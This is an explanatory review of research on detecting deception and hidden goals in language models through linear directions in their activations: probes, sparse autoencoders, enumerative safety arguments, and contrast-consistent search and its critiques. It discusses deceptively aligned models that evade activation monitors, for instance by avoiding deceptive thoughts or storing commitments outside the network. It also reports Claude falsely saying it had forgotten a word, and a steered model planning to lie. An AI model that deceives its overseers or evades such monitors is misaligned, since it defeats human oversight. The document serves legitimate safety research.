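# The assumption that AI deception and hidden goals appear as linear directions

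## Activations, directions and what it means to read them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside trained models. Researchers in the field have long hoped that the numbers a language model computes as it writes may reveal when it is lying. If so, a detector that needs little compute could read those numbers and catch a lie that nobody could catch from the text.

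Reading a model's internals matters most for very capable systems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) notes the common argument that a capable enough schemer would be extremely hard to tell from an honest model by its behaviour. One alternative is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) calls this source fragile, because developers have repeatedly put accidental training pressure on it and because models are getting better at working without it. The remaining option is to examine the model's internals. The most studied detectors that do this look for a *direction*, and plans that rely on them assume that deception corresponds to one.

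### From a word to a score

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an *activation*. We can treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per entry in the list. A direction in this space is a fixed set of weights, one per entry. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the products measures how far the activation lies along that direction.

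A *feature* is a property or intermediate variable that the model represents, such as the gender of a word or the curve of a line in an image. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three tighter definitions but commits to none. It is clearer about how features combine. Each feature has a direction W and a current strength x, and the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … over all the features present. Only this step from strengths to activation is linear, and the model may need any amount of nonlinear computation to work out the strengths from the text.

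A layer can have only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and a model may need far more features than that. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that, when each feature is rarely active, the network stores the extra features in overlapping directions. They call this *superposition*. The overlap causes interference, meaning that an active feature changes the readings of others. For example, if five directions are spread evenly over a plane, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and a feature at full strength adds about 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour. Part of what a detector measures along its own direction can therefore come from unrelated features with nearby directions.

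Researchers have two main ways of finding directions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer model. A *linear probe* is fitted to labelled examples. The researcher collects activations from honest and deceptive replies, fits one direction that separates them, and sets a threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the standard version as a logistic regression at a single layer and token. A simpler method averages the activations in each group and subtracts one average from the other, which can be done by hand when each activation has only three numbers. The difference between the two averages below is (2, 1, 0), which serves as the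 direction.

| Activation | Numbers | Score along (2, 1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average honest reply | (1, 0, 2) | 2 |
| Average deceptive reply | (3, 1, 2) | 7 |
| Midpoint, used as threshold | (2, 0.5, 2) | 4.5 |
| New reply | (2.5, 1, 5) | 6 |

The new reply scores 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 6, which is above 4.5, so the probe flags it. The reply's third number, 5, is far from the 2 in both averages, which might mean that the reply is unlike anything in the training examples. This difference doesn't affect the score because the probe gives the third number a weight of zero.

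*Steering* uses a direction to change an activation instead of reading it. The researcher adds the direction to the activation, or removes it, and observes how the output changes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known case, in which researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet and its output shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

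Reports on detectors often give two numbers, the *AUROC* and the *false positive rate*. The AUROC is the chance that a random deceptive reply scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three deceptive replies score 4, 6 and 7 and three honest ones score 2, 3 and 5, the deceptive reply scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all but the 4 and the 5), and the AUROC is about 0.89. The false positive rate is the share of harmless replies (here, the honest ones) that the detector flags, and it depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 4.5, the detector flags one of the three honest replies. With a threshold of 5.5, it flags none of them and still catches the same two deceptive replies. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds because it depends only on how the replies are ranked.

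### What "features are directions" claims

The slogan covers claims of very different strength. The *weak linear representation hypothesis* says that models represent many concepts as directions. Lee and colleagues define it even more weakly, as applying to "some features". The *strong* hypothesis extends this to everything a model represents and computes with. People who talk about reading a model's features often also assume that each direction has one meaning a human can understand. This assumption is logically separate from both hypotheses, since a model could store everything along directions and still use most of them for intermediate steps that nobody has a word for.

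The weak hypothesis has plenty of support. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists linear representations of sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, and political leaning, among others. The strong hypothesis faces counterexamples, such as models that represent the days of the week in a circle. A deception detector doesn't need the strong hypothesis, but it does need deception to be one of the features that models represent linearly, and Lee and colleagues point out that evidence about one feature does not establish linearity for another. They also argue that the weak hypothesis is nearly impossible to refute, because it covers only "some" features and a defender can always reply that the failed case was not one of them. They propose that researchers specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset whenever they claim linearity.

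Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the researcher defines the feature. Lee and colleagues cite a small model that learned the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black stone" against "white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% in the same model. The first result alone would have suggested a nonlinear code. "Deceptive" is also a category that people bring to the model, so a probe that fails to detect it may only mean that the model uses different categories.

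"Linear" is also ambiguous. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, concedes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the paper's definition mixed up the idea that a feature is one-dimensional with the idea that features add together and scale with intensity. He regards the adding and scaling as the deeper property. Weekdays represented as a circle can have that property while taking up two dimensions, and a probe for one fixed question, such as whether the day is Tuesday, would still find a direction to read.

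Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that even the word "direction" covers several mathematical objects. A difference of averages is a displacement between two points, while a probe's weights are a rule for scoring points. The worked example used (2, 1, 0) as both. If we double the first number in every activation and halve the next layer's weights on that number, the network computes exactly what it did before. But the displacement becomes (4, 1, 0), and the rule that reproduces the old scores becomes (1, 1, 0). So a direction's success as a probe is only indirect evidence that it is the right one to steer with, and vice versa.

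Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out when these different objects correspond. They start from counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ in only one respect, such as king and queen or man and woman, and they define a concept as that difference. A concept could then be linear in three senses: the differences within all its pairs point the same way, a probe can measure it, or adding a vector changes it without changing other concepts.

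The link between the shared difference and the probe takes one line of algebra. To choose the next word, a model multiplies its final activation λ by a vector γ for each candidate word, and the word's probability is proportional to exp(λ·γ). Hence

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

If the difference vectors for all the female–male pairs share a direction, one linear reading of λ gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a positive factor. The steering vector is the difference between the representations of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". "The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" proves that adding this vector to λ shifts the odds between king and queen without shifting the odds between English and French. The reading and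 steering vectors coincide if angles are defined so that concepts that can vary independently, like gender and language, are at right angles. The paper reports such directions for a variety of concepts in LLaMA-2 7B.

Little of this applies to deception. Lee and colleagues stress that the theorems cover only the last layer, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues take their readings between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. The method also needs pairs of single words, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example of a concept that has none. Deception seems unlikely to have such pairs either, because the same sentence can be honest from one speaker and a lie from another. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended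 the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal, but the theory still covers only the last layer.

The 2023 paper warns that if the French texts in a training set are mostly about men, a probe for French can end up partly measuring maleness. A deception probe can likewise end up partly measuring whatever else accompanies deception in its training examples.

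A probe can read a feature that the model does not use. According to Lee and colleagues, a successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but only an intervention such as steering can show that the output depends on it. A monitor can rely on the probe alone as long as its reading stays correlated with the model's behaviour. But if the behaviour does not depend on what the probe reads, the behaviour could continue after the reading has changed.

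### Falsehoods, lies, deception and hidden goals

Suppose a company's AI agent compares suppliers and reports that supplier B is the cheapest. If supplier A is cheaper, the agent has made a *false statement*, possibly because it misread a quote.

Whether the report is a lie depends on what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues train their detectors on "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false, and they note that such a statement can be true. An agent that believes A is cheaper and names B has lied, even if A raised its price that morning, making B cheaper. It is hard to establish what a language model believes, and they accept three kinds of grounds for attributing a belief to it. The preceding text may contain clear evidence for the fact, such as A's lower quote. The model may give a different answer once the researcher removes some pressure or incentive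 to answer falsely. Or the model may have succeeded at a training task that required it to learn the fact.

*Strategic deception* also requires an aim. Smith and colleagues define it as "systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome". They use a scale from the study of animals to show which behaviours do not meet this definition. A stick insect's body misleads predators without the insect deciding anything. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and would play differently against someone who had seen the cards. Only the poker player meets the definition. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice is probably more like the dog. For the purchasing agent, the test is whether it would still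 push B if it knew that the manager had already seen A's quote. Strategic deception does not require a lie. The agent could quote B's price correctly and leave A out, and Hollinsworth and colleagues say that their detectors are not meant to detect misleading truths of this kind.

A *hidden goal* is an objective that shapes a model's behaviour but that the model does not disclose. If training has given the agent a lasting preference for B, the agent can keep that preference through a thousand conversations about other things without saying anything false. It lies only when someone asks about the preference and it denies having it. Hollinsworth and colleagues created this situation with *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. Two of these models deny having the same goal in the same words, but only one has it, so a reader cannot tell from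 the transcript which one is lying.

### What a detector has to assume

Several things must be true for a score of 6 on a "deception direction" to mean that a model is deceiving someone, and each can be false even when the earlier ones are true.

1. Deceiving has an internal variable of its own. It might instead come out of many ordinary steps, none of which stands for deceit.
2. The variable is linear, so that a weighted sum of the activation recovers it at some layer and token.
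3. One direction covers many kinds of deceit, from a bluff in a game to a false report about sabotaged code.
4. The score follows what the model believes, rather than the topic, the tone or an instruction to play a liar.
5. The same method reaches goals as well as lies, including goals that nobody has thought to ask about.

A *safety case* (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) must also establish that the whole chain holds for the particular model under the conditions in which people will use it.

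## From a complete list of features to a claim about safety

The claim that features are directions came into alignment research from the study of image classifiers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that researchers study neural networks the way biologists came to study cells, by looking closely at the smallest parts. They claimed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. They also claimed that the weights between features form *circuits*, small subnetworks that carry out an understandable computation, and that similar features and circuits form in different models.

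Olah and colleagues called these claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims are still part of cell theory, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating clearly even if it might also turn out to be wrong. They also meant their claims partly as advice on how to study networks, which other researchers could follow before anyone had shown the claims to be true.

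Their main examples came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which some units respond to curved lines. They gave seven arguments that these units detect curves. For example, when they rotated an image that activated one unit, that unit's response faded and the unit for the next orientation began to respond. They could also read a procedure for detecting curves from the weights, and a version with weights set by hand behaved much like the original. They granted that the units might respond to something else in rare cases.

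This standard would be hard to meet for deception. Whether a model's statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, so researchers can't produce examples of lies as confidently as they can draw curves at any angle.

*Zoom In* also described an obstacle. Many units respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues attributed the multiple meanings to superposition and hoped researchers could one day "unfold" a network into units with one meaning each.

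### The argument for listing every feature

*Toy Models of Superposition* turned this obstacle into a safety problem. Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model will never "deliberately deceive" anyone, and they said that it was unclear how one might show this. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gave the example "a model will never lie". Taken together, the two texts make an argument with six premises:

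1. Safety requires claims about everything a model might do, including on inputs that nobody has tried.
2. Tests on a sample of inputs cannot establish such claims.
3. Features, and the circuits that connect them, account for all of the model's behaviour.
4. Researchers can find every feature and can tell when they have found them all.
5. People, or tools that people have reason to trust, can make sense of a list that long.
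6. Deliberate deception is recognisable in the features and circuits.

The word "never" is what rules out ordinary testing. Machine learning normally deals in averages over a distribution D of inputs, whereas the safety claim covers every input x:

$$\text{testing estimates } P_{x\sim D}(\text{the model lies on } x), \qquad \text{safety needs } \forall x:\ \text{the model does not lie on } x.$$

If a model lies in one conversation in a million, ten thousand randomly chosen test conversations have only about a 1% chance of including a lie. A larger sample would raise that chance, but not if the model lies only in circumstances that the test distribution leaves out. Olah thought the task might be slightly easier because perhaps only "deliberate" failures matter, but he said it was very unclear how to capture that idea.

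There are far too many possible inputs to check, so enumeration checks the parts of the network instead. A trained network has fixed weights and, on this view, a finite set of features. If those features account for all its behaviour, a claim about every feature also applies to inputs that nobody has tried. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list would also reveal "unknown unknowns", meaning safety problems that nobody had thought to test for.

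In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues suggest checking that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, rather than that the list contains no deception feature at all. A model that represents the world well must represent bad behaviour too. For example, it can't summarise a spy novel without some representation of deceit. For the purchasing agent that compares suppliers, the suggested claim might mean that nothing representing deceit influences the circuits that write its reports to the manager. To establish this, researchers would need to understand the circuits as well as the features.

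Superposition makes it hard to list all of a model's features. If each neuron represented one feature, researchers could simply list the neurons. If the features lay along perpendicular directions that didn't match the neurons, researchers could find one direction, remove it from the activations and look for the next. This procedure fails when the directions overlap. For example, if five features share a plane, removing the direction of one leaves the other four on a single line. Elhage and colleagues therefore use "solution to superposition" to mean any method that makes it possible to list the features.

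"Toy Models of Superposition" describes three kinds of solution to superposition. Developers could train models without superposition, which seemed feasible but likely to hurt performance. Researchers could leave the model alone and work out the feature directions afterwards. Or developers could reduce superposition during training to make the later search easier. Anthropic later used sparse autoencoders to search for feature directions in ordinary trained models.

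*Toy Models of Superposition*, which helped to popularise the idea of features as directions, also warned that interference between features can make one test for manipulation misleading. The test checks whether a new activation points in a similar direction to activations from known examples of deceptive behaviour. The simplest deception probes work in much the same way, so the warning is a reason to distrust a single direction read in isolation.

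Olah gives another reason in *Interpretability Dreams*. An image classifier may have a feature for dog heads in one layer and only features for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer before. A linear probe trained on the earlier layer would still detect dog heads, because snouts, fur and eyes together predict them very accurately. A deception probe could succeed in the same way without any feature for deception. This was one of his reasons for building up from small parts rather than searching for a chosen concept.

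### How much the argument assumes

Enumerating a model's features requires a much stronger version of the linear representation hypothesis than using a probe does. A claim about all of a model's behaviour fails if the model computes with anything missing from the list, including anything stored in a form that the search method can't find. Such a claim therefore comes close to requiring the strong hypothesis, which has known counterexamples. Features that take up several dimensions would be less of a problem if researchers could list those too.

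The length of the list is a separate difficulty. Large language models contain millions of neurons, and probably many more features because of superposition. Olah hoped that features would be organised, as curve detectors are by orientation, so that people could understand whole families at once. He thought that other AI systems might otherwise have to interpret the features, which raises the question of whether to trust those systems. He also worried that workarounds for this trust problem would make interpretability likely to fail in the same situations as other safety methods.

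The two texts offer the least defence for the premise that researchers could recognise deliberate deception. Neither explains how an analyst with a complete list of features and circuits would tell which ones amount to deceiving someone rather than describing deceit or predicting what a liar would do. Smith and colleagues later questioned whether any features or circuits correspond to deceiving.

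The proponents acknowledged how uncertain the plan was. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of their findings in toy networks would carry over to real ones. Olah called enumeration a "vague, highly speculative idea" and said the research direction built around it had a significant chance of not working. He described it as a "north star", so it is fairer to judge it as a research goal than as a method anyone claimed to have.

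### Hubinger's worst case

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, reached a similar view a few months before *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), he wrote that he could feel good about humanity's chances only in worlds with powerful interpretability tools. Without them, he argued, developers would have to get a model's internal structure right on the first try.

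Hubinger distinguished two kinds of understanding. *Best-case transparency* means picking some part of a model and working out what it does. *Worst-case transparency* means answering questions about the whole model, such as whether it contains a certain algorithm anywhere. Safety mostly needs the second kind, because someone who understands one harmless part of a model still knows little about the rest. When *Toy Models of Superposition* came out, Hubinger called it "quite exciting" and said that its aim of making claims about all features was the same as worst-case transparency.

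Hubinger was particularly concerned with *deceptive alignment*, in which a model understands the training process and plays along by behaving well. Such a model might misbehave only in situations that developers find very hard to simulate. Best-case transparency doesn't guarantee that developers would detect the deception, which could be in a part of the model that nobody has understood or arise from interactions between parts that people understand individually. A model that knew about interpretability tools could also adopt a simple policy such as rarely thinking about deception.

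This last possibility is a problem even for good detectors based on activations. Hubinger imagines a model that commits itself to acting aligned until something very strange happens, and only then reconsiders. The model could do this without knowing how its activations encode its thoughts, because it would only need to avoid certain thoughts until that time. A monitor that looked for active deception would have nothing to detect during months of ordinary use. A complete list of features and circuits might still reveal the commitment, though Hubinger notes that the model could store the commitment outside the network, in a database that it consults.

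His tech tree sets out eight levels of interpretability, and the hardest two must work on deceptive models. Suppose researchers had tools that could check any property of a model that was not trying to evade them. He points out that they could not rely on these tools until they knew that the model was not deceptive, which is what they would want to find out.

His preferred way around this was to look for a precondition for deception, such as planning over long periods. Developers could then train against that precondition before the model became deceptive. This requires tools that stay accurate under training pressure. If a tool detects a preference for gold coins and developers train the model until the tool no longer detects it, the preference might be gone, or the model might represent it in a way the tool misses. In 2022 Hubinger described progress on even the easier version of this problem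 as "essentially nonexistent". He also acknowledged that checking for a precondition fails if a model can become deceptive by some other route.

### Deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues had used a sparse autoencoder only on a one-layer model, so there was a worry that the method would not work on models of a useful size. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. They trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle layer, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

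The results included features for secrecy, influence and manipulation, treacherous turns, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. The text that activated them most strongly was mostly about people. The feature for biding one's time, for example, responded to lines of dialogue about waiting years for revenge.

Templeton and colleagues then tested whether these features affect what the model does. They set the secrecy feature to five times the highest value they had observed and let the model reason in a scratchpad before answering. The model planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. So the feature can push the model towards deceit when set to an extreme value. The experiment doesn't show that the feature is active, or has any influence, when the model deceives someone without this intervention.

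A second experiment began with a false statement that Claude made without any steering. The researchers gave Claude a word and asked it to forget the word. Claude replied that it had, although its architecture makes this kind of forgetting impossible. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When the researchers set this feature to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget it. Strengthening a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

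This suggestive result is the closest the paper comes to detecting a lie. The steered replies show that the model had the relevant information, so its original answer probably didn't come from ignorance alone. But the feature that drew attention was one for inner conflict, which a person might feel when making any hard choice, honest or not. The researchers also chose the prompt because it reliably produced an untruthful reply. One prompt can't show how often the feature is active during honest answers, which determines the false positive rate of a detector based on it.

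Templeton and colleagues distinguish knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying, and they say that finding deception features doesn't establish that a model actually lies. They weren't surprised to find such features, since the training data is full of stories about betrayal. They think it is more important to learn when the features activate. They also say their work hasn't shown any of the features to be useful for safety, only that many seem "*plausibly*" useful.

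Templeton and colleagues give an example of why a feature's activity is hard to interpret. When people asked Claude about itself with questions such as "How do you feel?", one of the features that became active was for AI escaping human control and threatening humanity. They suggest harmless explanations, such as that a model may use a concept of dangerous AI when it explains that it is not dangerous, though a reader could take the activity for a hidden intention.

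The most active features also may not be the ones that affect the output most. In one test, the researchers asked Claude to complete a sentence naming the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off each active feature in turn to see how much the answer "Sacramento" depended on it. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. The feature for California was one of the most important to the answer but ranked 97th by activity, so someone who scanned only the strongest activations could easily have missed it. The researchers describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

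### How far the list was from complete

*Scaling Monosemanticity* showed that sparse autoencoders work on a large model, but the list of features it produced was far from complete. The autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest one, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million usable features.

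Templeton and colleagues checked whether their dictionaries had features for concepts that the model clearly knew. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary contained features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often it appeared in the training data. They estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion working features to include one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

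This is a serious problem for a safety claim that begins with "never". Ordinary tests miss rare behaviours, and a feature that matters only during those behaviours may seldom be active in the data used to train the autoencoder. That data also contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. So the dictionary is most likely to have gaps where testing is weakest. Some results were encouraging. For example, features learned only from text also responded to images of the same things.

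A model may have a concept even if the dictionary has no feature for it. Templeton and colleagues note that a model can refer to a specific thing by combining more general features. For instance, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A model might represent an intention to mislead in the same way, by combining features for a listener's beliefs, a preferred outcome and a false sentence. An auditor could then read the complete list of features without finding one that looked like deceit.

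"Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024) says that its set of features was quite likely orders of magnitude short of complete. Finding every feature in every layer with the methods of 2024 would take much more compute than training the model itself. The paper calls this untenable and says that the field needs far more efficient algorithms. Even with a complete dictionary of features, researchers would still have to work out the circuits, and the paper raises doubts about whether features spread across several layers can be understood at all.

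### From "never" to "most problems"

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, still argued for the larger ambition in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argued that the way AI is trained could lead systems to develop an ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power. He wrote that nobody had yet seen solid evidence of this in real-world settings, partly because people cannot catch models thinking deceitful thoughts. In a passage that Reece (2025) quotes, he described the aim as the equivalent of a highly accurate MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model".

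Amodei's more modest practical goal was for Anthropic to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, according to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models*. A method that finds most problems could be very valuable, and researchers could measure progress towards it by planting known flaws in models and counting how many the method finds. But such a method would not support the claim that a model will never lie. The problems it misses may well include a deceptive model that has learned to avoid the available tools.

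Google DeepMind's interpretability team had become more doubtful about sparse autoencoders by then. In March 2025 it published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, which tested whether autoencoder features help to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts. On prompts unlike those in the training set, a plain linear probe on the raw activations performed almost perfectly, while probes limited to a few autoencoder features did less well. A probe limited to one feature could not fit its training examples. An ordinary probe could therefore find a direction for harmful intent, although no single autoencoder feature captured it well.

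This need not conflict with *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which directions made by subtracting activations usually failed to steer the model even where autoencoder features succeeded. Templeton and colleagues built those directions from only a few examples, and they warned against concluding that probes are useless in general. The DeepMind team had enough labelled data to train a classifier, and it wanted to detect a concept rather than change the model's behaviour. Together, the results suggest that autoencoders are more useful for exploring a model when labels are scarce, and that probes are better at detecting a concept that researchers can already label.

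The DeepMind team responded by giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025 it explained a broader change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, and now preferred to choose specific problems that matter for safety, try simple methods first and judge them by measurable results.

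By that standard, a probe for deception is attractive because it takes little compute and researchers can score it against labelled examples. But someone still has to supply the labels. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that listing all of a model's features would reveal dangers nobody had thought to look for, which a probe trained to recognise one known kind of behaviour can't do.

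## How truth directions became a plan for lie detection

Lie-detection probes also draw on older work in which researchers looked for directions without trying to explain the whole network. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that arithmetic on word vectors, the lists of numbers a network learns for each word from the text around it, captured relations between meanings. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen". The difference between two vectors could therefore represent a concept such as gender, although nobody had trained the network to represent gender.

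In 2016, Alain and Bengio introduced linear classifier probes to test what information each layer of a trained network holds. A year later, Radford and colleagues trained a model only to predict the text of reviews and found that one of its neurons tracked sentiment. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) cites both papers as background to its own search for honesty inside language models.

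If predicting text leads a model to represent gender and sentiment, it might also lead the model to represent truth, which is useful for many tasks. Researchers looked for a representation of truth because of a problem in alignment research.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, asked how people could find out what a model knows when they can't check the answer themselves. They called this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose the purchasing agent has found a pattern in thousands of quotes that no human auditor could spot, and the pattern shows that supplier B's safety certificates are forged. The agent's report to the manager might never mention the forgery.

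Researchers could train a probe on statements that people have labelled. But when the labels are correct, "what the model knows" and "what a person would conclude" match, so the training data doesn't favor a probe that detects the first over one that detects the second. The two differ only when people are wrong, as with the forged certificates, and those are the cases people wanted the probe for.

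The Alignment Research Center treated this as a theoretical problem about the worst case. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to make progress on it with existing models and proposed a method that uses no labels.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Their method, *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS), starts from yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?". For each question q, the researcher writes one text x⁺ that answers "Yes" and another x⁻ that answers "No", then runs the model on both and records its activations. CCS uses no labels for which answer is right.

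The two texts differ in their last word, "Yes" or "No", and in whether they are true. To remove the first difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" text's activation, and do the same for the "No" texts. They then fit a linear probe that turns each adjusted activation into a number p between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the text is true.

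The probe has to satisfy two conditions. A statement and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1, which gives the consistency term:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2.$$

A probe could satisfy this by answering 0.5 to everything. The confidence term penalises that:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

Training minimises the sum of the two terms, averaged over all the questions. The confidence term would not work alone either, because a probe could then call every statement false. Some possible outputs for one question show how the terms work together:

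| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To answer a question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). In the third row this gives 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". The fourth row has the same loss but the opposite answer, so the loss can't be used to tell a truth detector from a falsehood detector. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. They also suggested a way to work out which detector the method has found without using labels. If two statements have opposite truth values, joining them with "and" should produce a falsehood.

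Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to pass this test. For example, both texts about cats and mammals have the same topic, so a probe that detected only the topic of cats would give them the same score. Its lowest possible loss would be 0.20, with a score of 0.4 for each text. Truth differs between the two texts, and which one is true depends on the question, so subtracting the averages doesn't remove it.

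"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The averages exclude one model that had already trained on most of the datasets. CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one label. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS also transferred between tasks, averaging 71.8% across the datasets when trained on Amazon reviews.

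Burns and colleagues came closer to the original problem in one experiment, where they put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. In UnifiedQA, the only model this clearly affected, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But examples with correct answers had a similar effect on the model, so the unfamiliar format may have confused it rather than leading it to imitate falsehoods. The result therefore may not show that a probe can find what a model represents as true when the model is led to output something false.

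Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that lie, because they knew of no established way to do so. They suggested that an agent trained to play Diplomacy, a board game that rewards lying to other players, might learn to lie convincingly while still representing the truth. A probe could then find a contradiction between the agent's activations and its words. This would work only if the model can tell whether the statement is true and actually evaluates it at the time, and they said it was unclear when either condition holds.

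This plan can work without a variable for deception, because it needs only a probe that scores statements as true or false and a record of what the model asserted. If the purchasing agent writes that B is the cheapest and the probe scores that sentence as false, the mismatch is the evidence of a lie.

### Why consistency does not single out knowledge

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* criticized both CCS and an earlier set of probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained with labels. Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed after simple changes to the statements, such as adding "not". CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has found truth, since other properties can be consistent too.

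Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, turned this objection into a proof. Take any yes-no property h of a question, with the value 1 or 0. It could be whether the question mentions a cat. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[h - (1-(1-h))\big]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0.$$

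So a probe for cats can get a perfect score by combining the topic with the final word, rating "Yes" texts high when there is a cat and "No" texts high when there isn't. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that any CCS probe can be altered to give any set of answers without changing its loss.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems show that these probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. In practice, training could still find truth if it were the most prominent feature that fits, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

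In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues took prompts about film reviews and added "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the rest. Probes for the model Chinchilla-70B had classified the reviews well on the original prompts, but on the altered prompts their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Two standard methods that look for the main pattern in the activations now separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. CCS often separated them perfectly too, and whether it did depended only on the random numbers its training started from.

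Real data is unlikely to have "Banana" added to it, so another experiment used a person's opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then stated whether she thought the review was positive. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. This doesn't prove that they had found a representation of her beliefs, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, they may only have detected whether the word for her opinion matched the word at the end of the text.

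A subtler version left Alice's opinion unstated. The prompt began with examples in which she answered correctly except about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's answer about a company, while still doing well on other topics. The two simpler methods mostly gave the correct answer, so the failure isn't inevitable. But it resembles the failure a lie detector most needs to avoid, because the probe tracks what a character in the text would say rather than what is true.

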